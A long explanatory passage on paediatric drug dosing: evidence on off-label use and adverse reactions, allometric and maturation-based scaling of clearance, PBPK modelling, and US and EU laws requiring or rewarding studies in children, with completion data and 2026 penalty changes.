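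A more recent Spanish study, *Adverse drug reactions in paediatric surgery*, found a bigger difference. It followed 311 children admitted for operations between 2019 and 2021, of whom 80 had a reaction. Each additional off-label drug roughly tripled the odds of a reaction, while each additional drug of any kind raised them by 26%. But nearly a third of the reactions involved fentanyl combined with the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane, and in a study this small, one common combination can make off-label use in general look dangerous.

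National reporting systems cover more children but are less useful for measuring risk, because nobody knows how many children took each drug without a reaction. Joksimovic, Spasic and colleagues (2026), in *Serious Adverse Drug Reactions Associated with Off-Label and Unlicensed Drug Use*, analysed 2,037 Serbian reports from 2008 to 2021. Among reported reactions, 12.1% were serious when the drug was used off-label, compared with 9.2% when it was used on-label. After adjusting for age, type of drug and number of drugs, they found no independent link between off-label use and seriousness. Newborn age was the strongest predictor. The odds that a report was serious were about three times as high for newborns as for children aged two to eleven, though only 39 reports concerned newborns.

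In 60% of the off-label records, the drug was off-label because of the child's age, so adjusting for age may have removed part of the harm the study was meant to detect. That would be the case if newborns have more serious reactions because doctors are guessing at their doses. If they have more simply because they are fragile, the adjustment is right. We cannot tell from reports of reactions which explanation is correct.

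*Relationship between adverse drug reactions and unlicensed/off-label drug use in hospitalized children* (2021), the protocol for a French study in several hospitals, notes that few studies had found a significant link between the two. Overall, the evidence gives good reason to worry about particular drugs at particular ages, but much less reason to treat off-label status itself as a hazard. A label doesn't change what a drug does in the body, so a stronger test would compare children who take the same drug for the same illness, some at doses based on studies in children and others at doses scaled from adults.

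### Rose's case against the "therapeutic orphan"

Klaus Rose, a physician and consultant, has argued in a series of articles that Shirkey drew the wrong lesson from the disclaimers. *Rational Use of Medicine in Children* attributes the wording to corporate lawyers reacting to the harm antibiotics had done to premature newborns in the 1950s. On this account, the warnings were meant to protect companies from lawsuits, and nobody should have read them as medical findings about children in general.

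Rose also argues that "child" is a legal category. In 1979, FDA defined children as people aged 16 or under, but organs do not suddenly mature at 17. A 15-year-old may be as large as an adult, have a mature liver and kidneys, and have the same disease. Ettienne and Rose say that the dosing formulas of the 1960s generally worked well, except in premature newborns. They add that a 1999 lecture on "continued" drug disasters in children listed only cases in premature newborns.

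If that is right, requiring separate studies for everyone under a legal age wastes money and, more seriously, the time of sick children. *Pediatric melanoma* (Rose and Grant-Kels, 2018) applies the argument to a rare cancer. Melanoma in adolescents resembles the adult disease, while melanoma in younger children differs, and the paper contends that some studies that group adolescents with younger children add little or nothing to science. Ettienne and Rose also note that FDA has relaxed its approach in some cases. It accepted patients aged 2 to 79 in the main studies of a skin ointment, and it now recommends including adolescents with cancer in promising adult trials.

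This case is strong for adolescents. Researchers who already know how a drug behaves in adults often learn little more by repeating a whole trial in 16-year-olds, and waiting for that trial may seriously harm a teenager with cancer.

Rose's argument is much weaker for younger children. Rose accepts that premature newborns are different, but full-term newborns and young children differ from adults too. The safer chloramphenicol doses of 1960 gave full-term newborns half as much per kilogram as older infants, and some liver enzymes take years to reach adult activity. *COVID-19 and Treatment and Immunization of Children*, which makes much the same case as Rose, concedes that formulas could give doses that were too high or too low "at very young ages". The problem may extend to older children as well. When researchers studied the epilepsy drug gabapentin in children aged 3 and over, FDA concluded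 that those under 5 needed higher doses than expected. The Institute of Medicine reports that the studies also led to a warning about hostility and hyperactivity in children aged 3 to 12. An interferon-based treatment for hepatitis C slowed children's growth, which no trial in fully grown adults could have revealed.

The lack of known disasters among older children is also weaker evidence than Rose suggests. Even the sulfisoxazole deaths were discovered only through a controlled trial. A drug that merely worked poorly in six-year-olds, or slightly stunted their growth, would have been even harder to notice without a comparison group.

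### What the warnings achieved

If Rose is right that lawyers wrote the disclaimers, that supports one of Shirkey's complaints. A doctor with a sick child needed to know which dose to give and what to watch for, and the disclaimers included neither. In 1979 FDA required labels to include a section on use in children. Many companies complied by stating that safety and effectiveness had not been established.

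Doctors respond to official statements that point to a treatment. In September 2025 the FDA announced that it would add cerebral folate deficiency, a condition sometimes accompanied by symptoms of autism, to the label of leucovorin. According to HealthDay's *December 2024 to 2025 saw significant increase in leucovorin dispensing* (2026), pharmacies dispensed eight times as much of the drug to children in December 2025 as a year earlier. A disclaimer doesn't point to another treatment, so if every drug for a child's illness carries one, the doctor can only choose among them or leave the child untreated.

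In practice, the warnings moved responsibility to the prescriber, while the company kept the income from the sale. Doctors still had to estimate the dose, but they now did so against printed advice and had more to explain if the child was harmed. In 1977 the American Academy of Pediatrics called it unethical to keep a system that made almost every prescription for a child an uncontrolled experiment. These experiments did not yield results, because nobody had to record the dose, measure the drug's concentration in the child's blood or report whether the child recovered.

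## Scaling clearance by body size and maturity, 1932 to 2026

A constant dose per kilogram suits everyone only if clearance rises in proportion to weight, and paediatricians have recognised since the 1950s that it usually does not. Pharmacologists now commonly use allometric scaling, which predicts clearance from body weight raised to a power, usually 0.75. They add a maturation function to account for organs that are not yet fully functional. The power of 0.75 comes from research on animals' energy use, but Kudgus Lokken and colleagues report that pharmacologists still disagree about the right value for drugs.

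### From animal metabolism to drug clearance

A warm-blooded animal loses heat through its skin, so physiologists once expected its energy use at rest to be proportional to its surface area. *Body size and metabolism* (Kleiber, 1932) traces this "surface law" back to Robiquet and Tillaye in 1839. Doubling every length in a body multiplies its surface by four and its weight by eight, so surface area rises as weight to the power 2/3. Kleiber compared mammals of very different sizes and found that a power close to 3/4 fitted better. An animal 16 times as heavy as another would use a little over six times as much energy under the surface law, but eight times as much under Kleiber's power.

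Geometry usually gives powers in multiples of one third, so the 3/4 power needed an explanation. In 1997 West, Brown and Enquist proposed that it comes from the network of blood vessels. They assumed that the vessels branch until they reach every part of the body, that capillaries, the smallest vessels, are the same size in every species, and that pumping blood takes as little energy as possible.

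Suppose an animal has N capillaries. Each delivers the same flow of blood, so energy use is proportional to N. Because the vessels at every level of branching must between them reach the whole body, the length of the largest vessel, the aorta, is proportional to N^(1/3). Its width depends on the pulse. Each heartbeat sends a wave down the arteries, and the heart wastes energy if the wave bounces back where a vessel forks. The wave passes smoothly if the branches together have the same cross-section as the vessel they came from, which makes the aorta's cross-section proportional to N. Total blood volume rises in step with the volume of the aorta, so

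blood volume ∝ N^(1/3) × N = N^(4/3)

Minimising the energy needed to pump blood also makes blood volume proportional to body weight. Weight is therefore proportional to N^(4/3), so N and energy use are both proportional to weight^(3/4).

Blood must slow down in the capillaries so that oxygen can leave it, so the total cross-section of the vessels has to widen somewhere. The theory puts this widening in the small vessels. If vessels branched this way from the aorta onward, the power would be 1 instead of 3/4. Some of the theory's predictions agree well with measurements in mammals. For example, it predicts that the heart's output rises as weight to the power 0.75, and the measured power is 0.74. But Etienne, Apol and Olff report in *Demystifying the West, Brown & Enquist model of the allometry of metabolism* that biologists still argue about both the power and its cause, and have not generally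 accepted the model.

*Pharmacokinetic studies in children* credits the paediatrician Crawford with noticing in 1950 that drug clearance, like metabolic rate, rises roughly with surface area. In 1996 the pharmacologist Nick Holford proposed a standard way to scale clearance by size, and in 1997 he and the anaesthetist Brian Anderson applied the 0.75 power to children. The network theory came out a year after Holford's proposal, so it supported the rule but did not inspire it.

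Calvier, Krekels and colleagues (2016), in *Allometric Scaling of Clearance in Paediatric Patients*, point out that this use of the power also assumes that clearance behaves like metabolic rate and that small and large humans differ in the way that small and large species do. The second assumption is false for newborns. An adult cat weighs about as much as a newborn baby, but only the cat has mature kidneys.

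Data on human organs provide more direct evidence than data on other species. *Scaling clearance in paediatric pharmacokinetics* (Germovsek, Barker and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that kidney filtration rises as weight to the power 0.63 and liver volume as weight to the power 0.78. A power of 0.75 lies between these estimates, but they don't support it over other values in that range.

### Adding maturity

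The standard formula multiplies the effect of size by a maturation function:

child's clearance = adult clearance × (weight ÷ 70)^0.75 × maturation

maturation = PMA^h ÷ (PMA50^h + PMA^h)

The 70 kg adult is a convention that makes studies comparable. PMA is postmenstrual age, counted in weeks from the mother's last period before the pregnancy, so a baby born at full term has a PMA of 40 weeks. PMA50 is the age at which maturation reaches one half, and h sets how steeply the curve climbs. The curve is practically flat at 1 in adults, so both numbers have to come from measurements in babies or from knowledge of how their organs develop. For kidney filtration, pooled measurements from 923 people, from extremely premature babies to 31-year-old adults, give a PMA50 of 47.7 weeks and an h of 3.4. A typical baby born at term therefore reaches the halfway point about eight weeks after birth.

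If a 70 kg adult clears a drug at 10 litres an hour, entirely by kidney filtration, simple proportion gives a 20 kg child a clearance of 10 × 20/70, or 2.9 litres an hour. The power rule gives 3.9, and maturation makes no difference because the child's kidneys are mature. The child therefore needs about 37% more drug per kilogram than the adult.

For a 3.5 kg newborn, simple proportion gives 0.5 litres an hour and the power rule gives 1.06. At 40 weeks the maturation function equals 0.35, which brings the prediction down to 0.38. The same arithmetic for four patients gives these clearances in litres an hour:

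| Patient | Simple proportion | Power rule alone | Power rule with maturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature baby, PMA 28 weeks, 1 kg | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Term newborn, 3.5 kg | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| One-year-old, 10 kg | 1.43 | 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Child, 20 kg | 2.86 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

If the last column is right, simple proportion overpredicts the newborn's clearance by a third, while the more sophisticated power rule predicts nearly three times the true value. Simple proportion ignores two effects that partly cancel. Small bodies clear more per kilogram, which would roughly double the newborn's clearance, but immature kidneys cut it to about a third of what it would otherwise be. The power rule corrects only for size, so nothing offsets the error from ignoring immaturity.

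With these numbers, the two errors cancel at about two months of age. Before that, simple proportion gives too much drug. In the premature baby it gives about two and a half times too much, the kind of error doctors made with chloramphenicol. By one year, it gives about a third too little.

How well the errors cancel also depends on the drug. For morphine, which the liver removes, Holford (2008), in a presentation published by the European Medicines Agency, gives a PMA50 of 58 weeks, an h of 3.6 and an adult clearance of 81 litres an hour. With these values, the full formula gives a clearance of 1.8 litres an hour for a term newborn, while scaling in proportion to weight gives 4.1. If a doctor had found that adult doses per kilogram worked tolerably well in newborns for a drug that the kidneys filter, and dosed morphine the same way, the newborns would get more than double the right exposure.

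### Testing the power rule on imaginary drugs

Used alone, the 0.75 power predicts clearance poorly in the youngest patients. Calvier and colleagues cite comparisons with real drugs in which it overpredicted clearance by more than 200% in infants and by more than 3,000% in premature newborns. Because researchers had studied only a limited number of drugs across childhood, Calvier and colleagues tested the rule on 12,620 hypothetical drugs, which varied in how tightly they attach to proteins in the blood, how readily they enter red blood cells and how fast liver enzymes break them down. They calculated a "true" clearance for each drug at seven ages between one day and 15 years, using a physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model based on organ sizes, blood flows and enzyme activity. They counted a prediction as accurate if it came within 30% of that value.

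They began with 127 of these drugs and let only growth affect clearance, with liver enzymes set at adult strength. The power for size that gave the right answer ranged from 0.50 to 1.20, depending on the drug and the child's age, so 0.75 did not work throughout. The largest error from using 0.75 was 278%, in one-day-old babies, for the only drug in this group that the kidneys filter. For the other 126, which the liver removes, the error never exceeded about 32%.

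The 278% figure is weaker evidence against the standard formula than it looks. Calvier and colleagues treated all growth in kidney filtration as an effect of size, whereas the standard formula attributes much of a newborn's slow filtration to immaturity and corrects for it separately. In the worked example, the power rule alone overpredicts the newborn's clearance by about 180% for the same reason, and the maturation function removes the error. The liver allows a fairer test because the organ's growth is easier to separate from the development of its enzymes, and a power of 0.75 did reasonably well there.

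In a second set of simulations using all 12,620 drugs, Calvier and colleagues also let enzymes, blood proteins and the share of red cells in the blood change with age. From the age of five, the power rule was accurate as long as the relevant enzyme was close to adult activity. In babies aged one day and one month, the rule's error exceeded 50% for at least some drugs handled by each enzyme they examined. When an enzyme had half its adult activity or less, the rule overpredicted the clearance of many drugs by more than 50% at any age. For most drugs that the kidneys filter, the rule was accurate from the age of one. These results describe healthy children of typical size, and they give rare kinds of drug as much weight as common ones.

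Accurate predictions above age five are weak evidence that 0.75 is the right power, because the choice of power matters less as a child approaches adult weight. Lowering the power from 0.78 to 0.63, the values for liver volume and kidney filtration respectively, raises predicted clearance by 23% in an 18 kg five-year-old, 57% in a 3.5 kg newborn and 89% in a 1 kg premature baby. van Rongen, Krekels and colleagues (2022), in *An Update on the Use of Allometric and Other Scaling Methods*, conclude that from age five even scaling clearance in direct proportion to weight usually gives a result within 50% of the PBPK value. *Pharmacokinetic studies in children* recommends the power rule from age two, which is reasonable for drugs whose enzymes mature early but not for all drugs.

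### Powers that change with age or weight

The pharmacologist Iftekhar Mahmood proposed using different powers for different ages, which avoids the need for a separate maturation function. In the version that van Rongen and colleagues describe, the power is 1.1 up to three months, 1.0 up to two years, 0.9 up to five years and 0.75 after that. The version that Germovsek and colleagues tested starts at 1.2. A power above 1 makes clearance per kilogram fall as bodies get smaller, so it has a similar effect to a maturation function. For the newborn in the worked example, a power of 1.1 gives a clearance of 0.37 litres an hour, almost the same as the full formula, but a power of 1.2 gives only 0.27.

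This method's weakness is that its predictions jump at certain ages. Predicted clearance rises by 19% on the day a 12 kg child turns two, and by 23% on the day an 18 kg child turns five. Like the Australian handbook's sudden change in cefuroxime dose at age two, these jumps do not correspond to any change in the child's body.

Biphasic models use weight in place of age, raising it to one power for light children and another for heavier ones. One such model uses a power of 1.25 up to 9 kg and 0.76 above that. If both parts scale from the same 70 kg adult, as they did in Germovsek and colleagues' comparison, a baby's predicted clearance nearly triples when the baby passes 9 kg. Giving each part its own multiplier would remove the jump but add another number to estimate.

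A smoother alternative lets the power vary continuously with weight. *A Bodyweight-Dependent Allometric Exponent for Scaling Clearance Across the Human Life-Span* justifies this with evidence from several drugs that a fixed power of 0.75 overestimates clearance in newborns and underestimates it in infants. When Germovsek and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to midazolam, a sedative that the liver removes, the power fell from 1.35 in the smallest babies to about 0.6 in adults, mostly at around 7 kg.

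But weight alone cannot distinguish a premature baby from a small baby born at term. Suppose two babies each weigh 2 kg, one at a PMA of 32 weeks and the other at 40. A model based only on weight predicts the same clearance for both. With the standard formula and the kidney values above, the older baby's clearance is about 70% higher, so the two should not receive the same daily dose.

### Whether to fix the power in advance

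Researchers who study a drug in newborns may have only a few blood samples from each of a few dozen babies. They must decide whether to use these samples to estimate the power of body weight that clearance scales with, or to assume it is 0.75 and estimate only the model's other parameters. Holford and Anderson favor assuming 0.75, as do Germovsek and colleagues.

Their best argument is that size and maturity increase together, so analysts often cannot separate their effects using data from children. For kidney filtration, the pooled measurements give a PMA50 of 47.7 weeks if the power is fixed at 0.75. When the analysts estimated the power as well, they obtained 0.63 and a PMA50 of 55.4 weeks. After allowing for size, a term newborn's kidneys have 35% of their adult function under the first model and 25% under the second. Yet for a drug with an adult clearance of 10 litres an hour, both models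 predict about 0.38 litres an hour in that newborn, so more measurements of newborns' clearance would hardly help to choose between them.

Estimates from individual drugs are even less stable. Germovsek and colleagues cite an analysis of 56 drugs by McLeay and colleagues, in which the power averaged 0.65 and ranged from roughly 0.1 to 1.2. Some of that spread may be real, but much of it could come from small studies. If everyone fixes the power at the same value, the other estimates can be compared across studies. A team with few patients can then borrow the maturation curve of a similar drug and use its own data to test, for example, whether an infection slows clearance.

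*Anakinra Pilot*, the plan for a trial of anakinra, a drug that blocks inflammation, in premature babies, takes this approach. It fixes the power at 3/4 for clearance and 1 for volume of distribution, citing theory and experience with other drugs. These choices also affect how often a child needs a dose. Half-life depends on volume divided by clearance, so once clearance has matured, half-life rises as weight to the power 1/4. A 20 kg child's half-life is then about 73% of an adult's, and the same daily dose may work better split into smaller, more frequent amounts. Two earlier analyses of anakinra found that younger children had lower exposure than older ones given the same dose per kilogram, as the power rule predicts.

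Holford, Heo and colleagues (2013) make the broadest claim for the standard formula in *A pharmacokinetic standard for babies and adults*. They argue that bodies handle medicines in largely predictable ways from premature birth to old age, and that most apparent effects of age are effects of size. In a 2008 presentation, Holford proposed replacing the saying that children are not small adults with "Adults are BIG Children" and "Children are OLD Babies".

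Calvier and van Rongen's group in Leiden replies that no single power is right for every drug and age, even when growth is the only thing that changes. A maturation function fitted alongside a fixed power therefore absorbs any error in that power. The formula may still predict clearance well in the babies who supplied the data, but its PMA50 no longer reliably measures organ maturity. The error could reappear when someone uses the curve for another drug. van Rongen and colleagues find that a curve can be reused this way only if the two drugs bind to blood proteins similarly and the liver removes them with similar efficiency, even when the same enzyme breaks both down.

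Germovsek and colleagues collected 66 published clearance values for gentamicin and 57 for midazolam, from newborns to adults, and fitted the standard formula and more than a dozen alternatives to them. No alternative fitted better than the standard formula in every age group, and they concluded that they had no evidence to reject it.

This test favored the standard formula, because a rival had to beat it in all five age groups. For midazolam, three rivals fitted better overall, by 9 to 11 points on the Akaike information criterion, which includes a penalty for extra adjustable parameters. Statisticians often regard a gap of ten points as strong evidence. But the rivals' extra parameters made some of their predictions very uncertain. One of the best-fitting models had an estimate so imprecise that Germovsek and colleagues could not calculate a confidence interval for its predictions.

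The leading models differed enough to change some doses. They implied midazolam doses of 24 to 44 micrograms per kilogram an hour for a typical newborn, or 32 to 44 after Germovsek and colleagues excluded models with unstable estimates. For a one-year-old, the range was 144 to 195. In older children, the doses were close enough that a hospital would round them to the same dose using its usual steps.

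Much of the dispute depends on whether anyone has already measured the drug in babies. If someone has, scaling by a fixed power of weight is a useful convention and the maturation function can correct most of its errors, but without such measurements nothing corrects them. Germovsek and colleagues say that researchers ultimately need data from children before they can decide on doses. Until those data exist, dosing a newborn with an unfamiliar drug requires knowing how that drug leaves the body, which the weight formula does not include.

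### Building a child from organs and enzymes

PBPK models are designed to supply that knowledge. They represent the body as organs connected by blood flow. The modeller enters the drug's properties, usually from laboratory experiments, and checks that the model reproduces concentrations measured in adults, then replaces the adult organs, flows, enzymes and blood proteins with those of a child of a given age and runs the model again.

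The simplest model of the liver, a well-stirred tank, shows why this can give a different answer for each drug:

liver clearance = Q × E ÷ (Q + E)

Here Q is blood flow to the liver, and E is how fast the enzymes could clear the drug if blood flow were unlimited, after allowing for the share of drug attached to proteins. Suppose Q is 90 litres an hour. A drug with an E of 10 has a clearance of 9 litres an hour, and halving enzyme activity nearly halves it, to 4.7. A drug with an E of 900 has a clearance of 82, and halving enzyme activity lowers it only to 75, because the liver was already removing most of the drug that reached it. But if a newborn's enzymes have a tenth of adult activity, the second drug's clearance falls to 45, even before the model allows for a smaller liver. Blood flow is the main limit on this drug's clearance in adults, but enzyme activity also matters in newborns. A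 single maturation curve multiplied by a power of weight can't represent how clearance changes with enzyme activity for both drugs.

Because PBPK models take time, skill and a lot of data, van Rongen and colleagues worked out when a simpler method is enough. They combined several simulation studies into tables that recommend a method according to the child's age and the drug's properties. *Scaling Drug Clearance from Adults to the Young Children* (Calvier, Krekels and colleagues, 2019) belongs to the same line of work. For a one-month-old taking a drug that the kidneys filter and that binds to albumin, van Rongen and colleagues recommend simple proportion, which fits with the way errors nearly cancel at that age. For a drug that an adult's liver removes very efficiently, through an enzyme that matures late, they recommend a full PBPK model until after the first birthday.

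These recommendations depend on the accuracy of the PBPK models, because the tables use the models' output as the true values. Some of the models' inputs are uncertain. For example, van Rongen and colleagues list three published estimates of the activity in one-year-olds of CYP1A2, the main liver enzyme that breaks down theophylline: 35%, 47% and 153% of the adult level. Depending on the estimate used, a modeller could predict that a one-year-old breaks down theophylline much more slowly or much faster per gram of liver than an adult.

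The values for UGT2B7, the enzyme that metabolizes most morphine, raise a similar problem. In the table, its activity is 13% of the adult level at one year and 32% at five. But on Holford's curve, size-adjusted morphine clearance reaches about 84% of its mature value by the first birthday. Activity per gram of liver and whole-body clearance are different quantities, and infants have large livers for their weight, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Van Rongen and colleagues found maturation data for only four of the kidney transporters that pump drugs into the urine, and those data were limited.

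The Leiden group nevertheless calls PBPK the gold standard for predicting children's clearance, citing studies in which scaled adult models matched children's measured values. However, Germovsek, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Pharmacokinetic–Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Pediatric Drug Development*, warn that missing laboratory data can lead to poor predictions and that the field has no well-defined standard for validating these models. Modellers often report the average fold error, the typical ratio of predicted to measured values. In its basic form, opposite errors can cancel out, so predicting double the measured value in one baby and half in the next gives a perfect score. Modellers also commonly accept predictions within a factor of two, but simple proportion would meet that standard for the term newborn in the worked example.

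Recent work has improved the data on newborns' kidney function and exposed a weakness in the standard maturation curve. Radboudumc's *Research sets standard for renal function of newborn babies* reports that Nori Smeets and colleagues at this Dutch hospital combined data on almost a thousand healthy babies from fifty studies and found that filtration doubled in the first five days after birth. PMA barely changes in five days, so the standard curve rises only about 4% over the same period. If the curve is right on average for that week, it overpredicts clearance on the day of birth, when a sick newborn may well get a first dose of gentamicin. A PBPK model that takes its kidney function from the same curve will have the same error.

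Direct measurements in 333 newborns support the same conclusion. Of seven models of kidney filtration, the one using birth weight and days since birth predicted these measurements best, and the one using current weight and PMA came second. Smeets and colleagues also proposed an equation that estimates a baby's filtration from body length and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. They tried it in almost fifty babies in hospital. Unlike weight or age, a creatinine test can show that a particular baby's kidneys are working unusually slowly.

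## Laws that reward or require studies in children, 1997 to 2026

Until 1997, US law gave drug companies little reason to measure how children's bodies handle their drugs. Congress has since passed one law that rewards companies for studying drugs in children and another that requires them to. The European Union does both in one law.

### Six extra months without generic competition

In 1997 Congress created paediatric exclusivity, which it renewed in 2002 through the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA). If a company studies its drug in children in the way FDA asks, makers of generic copies must wait another six months before they can compete. The National Academies' *Policy Framework for BPCA and PREA* describes how this worked in early 2012. FDA sent the company a written request that specified the age groups, the number of patients, what to measure and the deadline. About 80%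 of these requests began as proposals from the company. The company could decline, but if it accepted and met the terms, it got the six months even if the studies showed that the drug did not work in children.

The six months extend a drug's existing patent or other legal protection, and they cover every product with the same active molecule. For example, the maker of risedronate studied it in children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a brittle-bone disease, and in return received six more months without generic competition in treating adults with osteoporosis.

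The size of the reward therefore depends on sales to adults, not on how much children need the study. Suppose generic competition would cut a company's sales by 80%. A six-month delay preserves $800 million in sales for a drug that brings in $2 billion a year, but only $8 million for a drug that brings in $20 million. If the studies cost $10 million in each case, the first company gains far more than it spends, while the second is better off declining to do them.

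A drug whose patents and other protections have expired has nothing to extend. Congress therefore asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to list the older drugs that most needed study in children, and to consider paying for the work if the manufacturer refused FDA's request. Manufacturers nearly always refused. From 2002 through 2005, one accepted a request to study an off-patent drug, and none did between the law's renewal in 2007 and 2011. By December 2011, FDA had received results from at least five studies that NIH had funded. The lack of an incentive for off-patent drugs matters a lot for newborns, because many of the drugs they receive are old, such as gentamicin, which went off patent decades ago.

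### From the Pediatric Rule to the Pediatric Research Equity Act

FDA doubted from the start that the reward would be enough. It expected companies to study the drugs for which six months of protection was worth the most, and to turn down expensive studies in newborns and young children. The 1997 law also offered no reward for studying antibiotics or biologics, such as vaccines, and did not ensure that results would reach the label. In December 1998 FDA therefore issued the Pediatric Rule, which required companies to study certain drugs in children.

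The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons challenged the Pediatric Rule, and in October 2002 a federal court in Washington ruled that FDA lacked the legal authority to issue it. Congress gave FDA that authority in December 2003 by passing the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA), which also covered applications that companies had submitted since April 1999, when the rule took effect.

PREA applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration. The company must provide enough data to judge whether the drug is safe and effective in each relevant age group and to choose a dose. It may also have to develop a liquid or another form that young children can take. But FDA can usually require studies only of the disease named in the application. Under BPCA, it can also ask for studies of other diseases, including those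 for which it has never approved the drug in adults.

PREA generally exempts drugs with an "orphan" designation, which FDA gives to treatments for rare diseases. Since August 2020, companies have also had to study some new adult cancer drugs in children, even when children never get the adult cancer. This requirement applies if the drug acts on a molecule that plays a substantial part in a childhood cancer.

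FDA can waive the requirement for all children or for particular ages. It waived studies of an injection for wrinkles beside the nose because children don't have them. It also waived studies of tesamorelin, which reduces abdominal fat in some people with HIV, because the drug could raise growth hormone and make a child grow too tall. When FDA grants a waiver because a drug is likely to be unsafe or ineffective in children, the label must include that information.

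FDA can also defer the studies until after it approves the drug for adults. Adults then do not have to wait for research in children, but the company can sell the drug, and doctors can prescribe it to children off-label, before that research is finished.

### The European system

The EU's Paediatric Regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies to plan studies in children much earlier. After its first trials in adults, a company must submit a paediatric investigation plan to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The plan describes the proposed studies for each age group, the forms of the drug children will need, and any waivers or deferrals the company wants. EMA will not accept an application to market the drug without a plan. A company that completes its plan can receive six more months of patent-like protection.

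This gives EMA leverage when a company most wants something from it. But the early deadline can force companies to plan studies in children before they know the right dose for adults, and they may have to revise the plan after later trials. In the United States in 2012, FDA did not formally assess a company's plan until the company applied for approval, after most of the adult research was over. US law now requires companies to submit an initial plan earlier. In both systems, a deferral allows the drug onto the market before the studies in children are complete, and regulators then have much less leverage.

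### What companies have completed

The US requirement has produced a lot of research. *The Dark Side of PREA*, by the lawyer Karst (2026), cites an FDA count of 541 products assessed under the law since 2012. Studies in children have also corrected doses, as with gabapentin. But the FDA count doesn't show how many required assessments are missing, and the agency's annual totals of label changes don't show how many changes were due.

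*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) compared what FDA had required with what companies delivered. Of the 552 new drugs that FDA's main drug centre approved from 2011 to 2023, 179 (about a third) had at least one PREA requirement. Companies later discontinued 13 of these, which left 166 drugs and 338 required studies. The researchers followed these to the end of 2024 using approval letters, FDA databases and drug labels. They counted a study as complete when the company submitted its report, even if FDA had not yet accepted it.

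Companies should have finished 222 of the studies by the end of 2024. They finished 54 (24.3%) by the original deadline and 122 (55.0%) in total. More than half of the 222 had received extensions, averaging 2.9 years. Five years after a drug's approval, companies had completed an estimated 24.8% of the studies, compared with 44.4% under the original timetable. At ten years, the figures were 59.5% and 92.0%.

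The chance of completion depended heavily on what the study was meant to measure:

| Main purpose of the study | Studies required | Average planned duration | Completed, of those due | Completed on time, of those due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 175 | 6.5 years | 46.6% | 19.4% |
| Safety | 110 | 5.3 years | 55.7% | 28.6% |
| Pharmacokinetics or pharmacodynamics | 53 | 3.2 years | 71.4% | 28.6% |

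McGonigle and colleagues found that the odds of completion were about 6.5 times as high for studies of pharmacokinetics or pharmacodynamics as for efficacy studies, after adjusting for age group, type of drug and other factors. The uncertainty is wide, from 2.4 to 17.8, but higher odds make sense because these studies can often rely on blood samples taken over a short period. Doctors therefore tend to wait longest for evidence that a drug works in children, which scaled doses cannot provide.

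Completion also varied by the kind of drug. Companies finished 64% of the studies of drugs for infections but only 40% of those for drugs that act on the nervous system. None of the 15 studies of drugs that modify the immune system finished on time.

Only 18.3% of the 338 studies included newborns, while 79.3% included adolescents. Part of this difference is reasonable, because many diseases that new drugs treat do not occur in newborns. Still, required research is scarcest at the age where predictions from adult data are least reliable. This somewhat supports Rose's complaint that too much effort under these laws goes to adolescents, although many of the studies with adolescents also included younger children.

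Of the FDA-required studies that were due, companies completed 51% of those that included newborns and 57% of those that included adolescents. Only 49 of the studies due included newborns, too few to show a clear difference or to rule out a large one.

### How long results take to reach the label

The 222 studies due by the end of 2024 involved 117 drugs. By then, information from the studies had been added to the labels of 64 of those drugs (54.7%). Of the 64, 45 were newly approved for use in children, and 12 that were already approved for children were approved for a wider age range. The other seven labels now said that the drug lacked safety or effectiveness in children.

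Wider age ranges were added to labels an average of 3.8 years after a drug's first approval, and new approvals for children after 5.7 years. Findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective took an average of 8.3 years to reach the label. The 8.3-year average comes from only seven drugs, but the delay is worrying because doctors could prescribe these drugs to children in the meantime.

McGonigle and colleagues could not determine why negative findings took longer. Companies have a commercial reason to hurry an approval for children but little reason to hurry a warning. The trials behind negative findings may also take longer to run, or companies may repeat a trial that fails. Neither explanation would excuse leaving doctors without information that a company already had, but the public records don't show when each company learned its results.

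### Why required studies run late

FDA approves about 70% of companies' requests for more time, and its public tracking sheet lists only vague reasons for the delays, such as "additional time required to prepare the study report and/or submission". FDA sometimes drops a requirement altogether. In 2015 it required two paediatric studies of rolapitant, a drug for nausea and vomiting caused by chemotherapy. It modified them in 2019 and released the company from them in 2020, without publishing a reason.

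Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Many of these diseases are rare in children, and families can often get the drug without joining a trial. FDA also sets requirements one drug at a time, without accounting for competition between trials for the same patients. Suppose five companies must each enrol 100 children with a disease, and only 80 children a year are willing to join a trial. Enrolling all 500 would take more than six years, even if no company caused any delay. A longer deadline would help these companies, and so would a decision about which of the five drugs children need most.

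Companies may also delay because they face few consequences for doing so. Public records are not enough to separate the two causes. The difference affects what a penalty would achieve, because a fine may persuade a company to open more trial sites but can't increase the number of patients.

### The 2026 change to US penalties

Before 2026, FDA had to send a non-compliance letter to any company that missed a PREA deadline and publish the letter with the company's reply. It could also treat the drug as misbranded, and then seek a court order against the company or have the drug seized. It could not withdraw the drug's approval or fine the company for missing the deadline, although it could fine companies that neglected required studies in adults. Seizing a drug that adults depend on would harm those patients, so FDA had few practical options beyond publicly embarrassing the company.

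President Trump signed the Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act on 3 February 2026 as part of a large spending law. The act is named after a teenager with cancer who campaigned for it in the last months of her life. It changed the section on missed studies, which Karst reproduces in both versions. The old version ruled out action under section 303, the part of US drug law that sets fines and prison terms. The new version allows it "only if such person demonstrated a lack of due diligence".

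FDA must first send the non-compliance letter and give the company 45 days to answer. It must then review the answer and decide whether the company lacked due diligence. It still cannot withdraw the drug's approval for this failure, and it cannot use section 303 if the drug is no longer on the market. FDA's reports to Congress must list every penalty, with the drug, the company and the amount.

The penalties may not have applied immediately. A November 2025 version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act* (2025), limited them to failures that occurred at least 180 days after enactment. If the final law kept that delay, FDA could penalize only failures on or after 2 August 2026.

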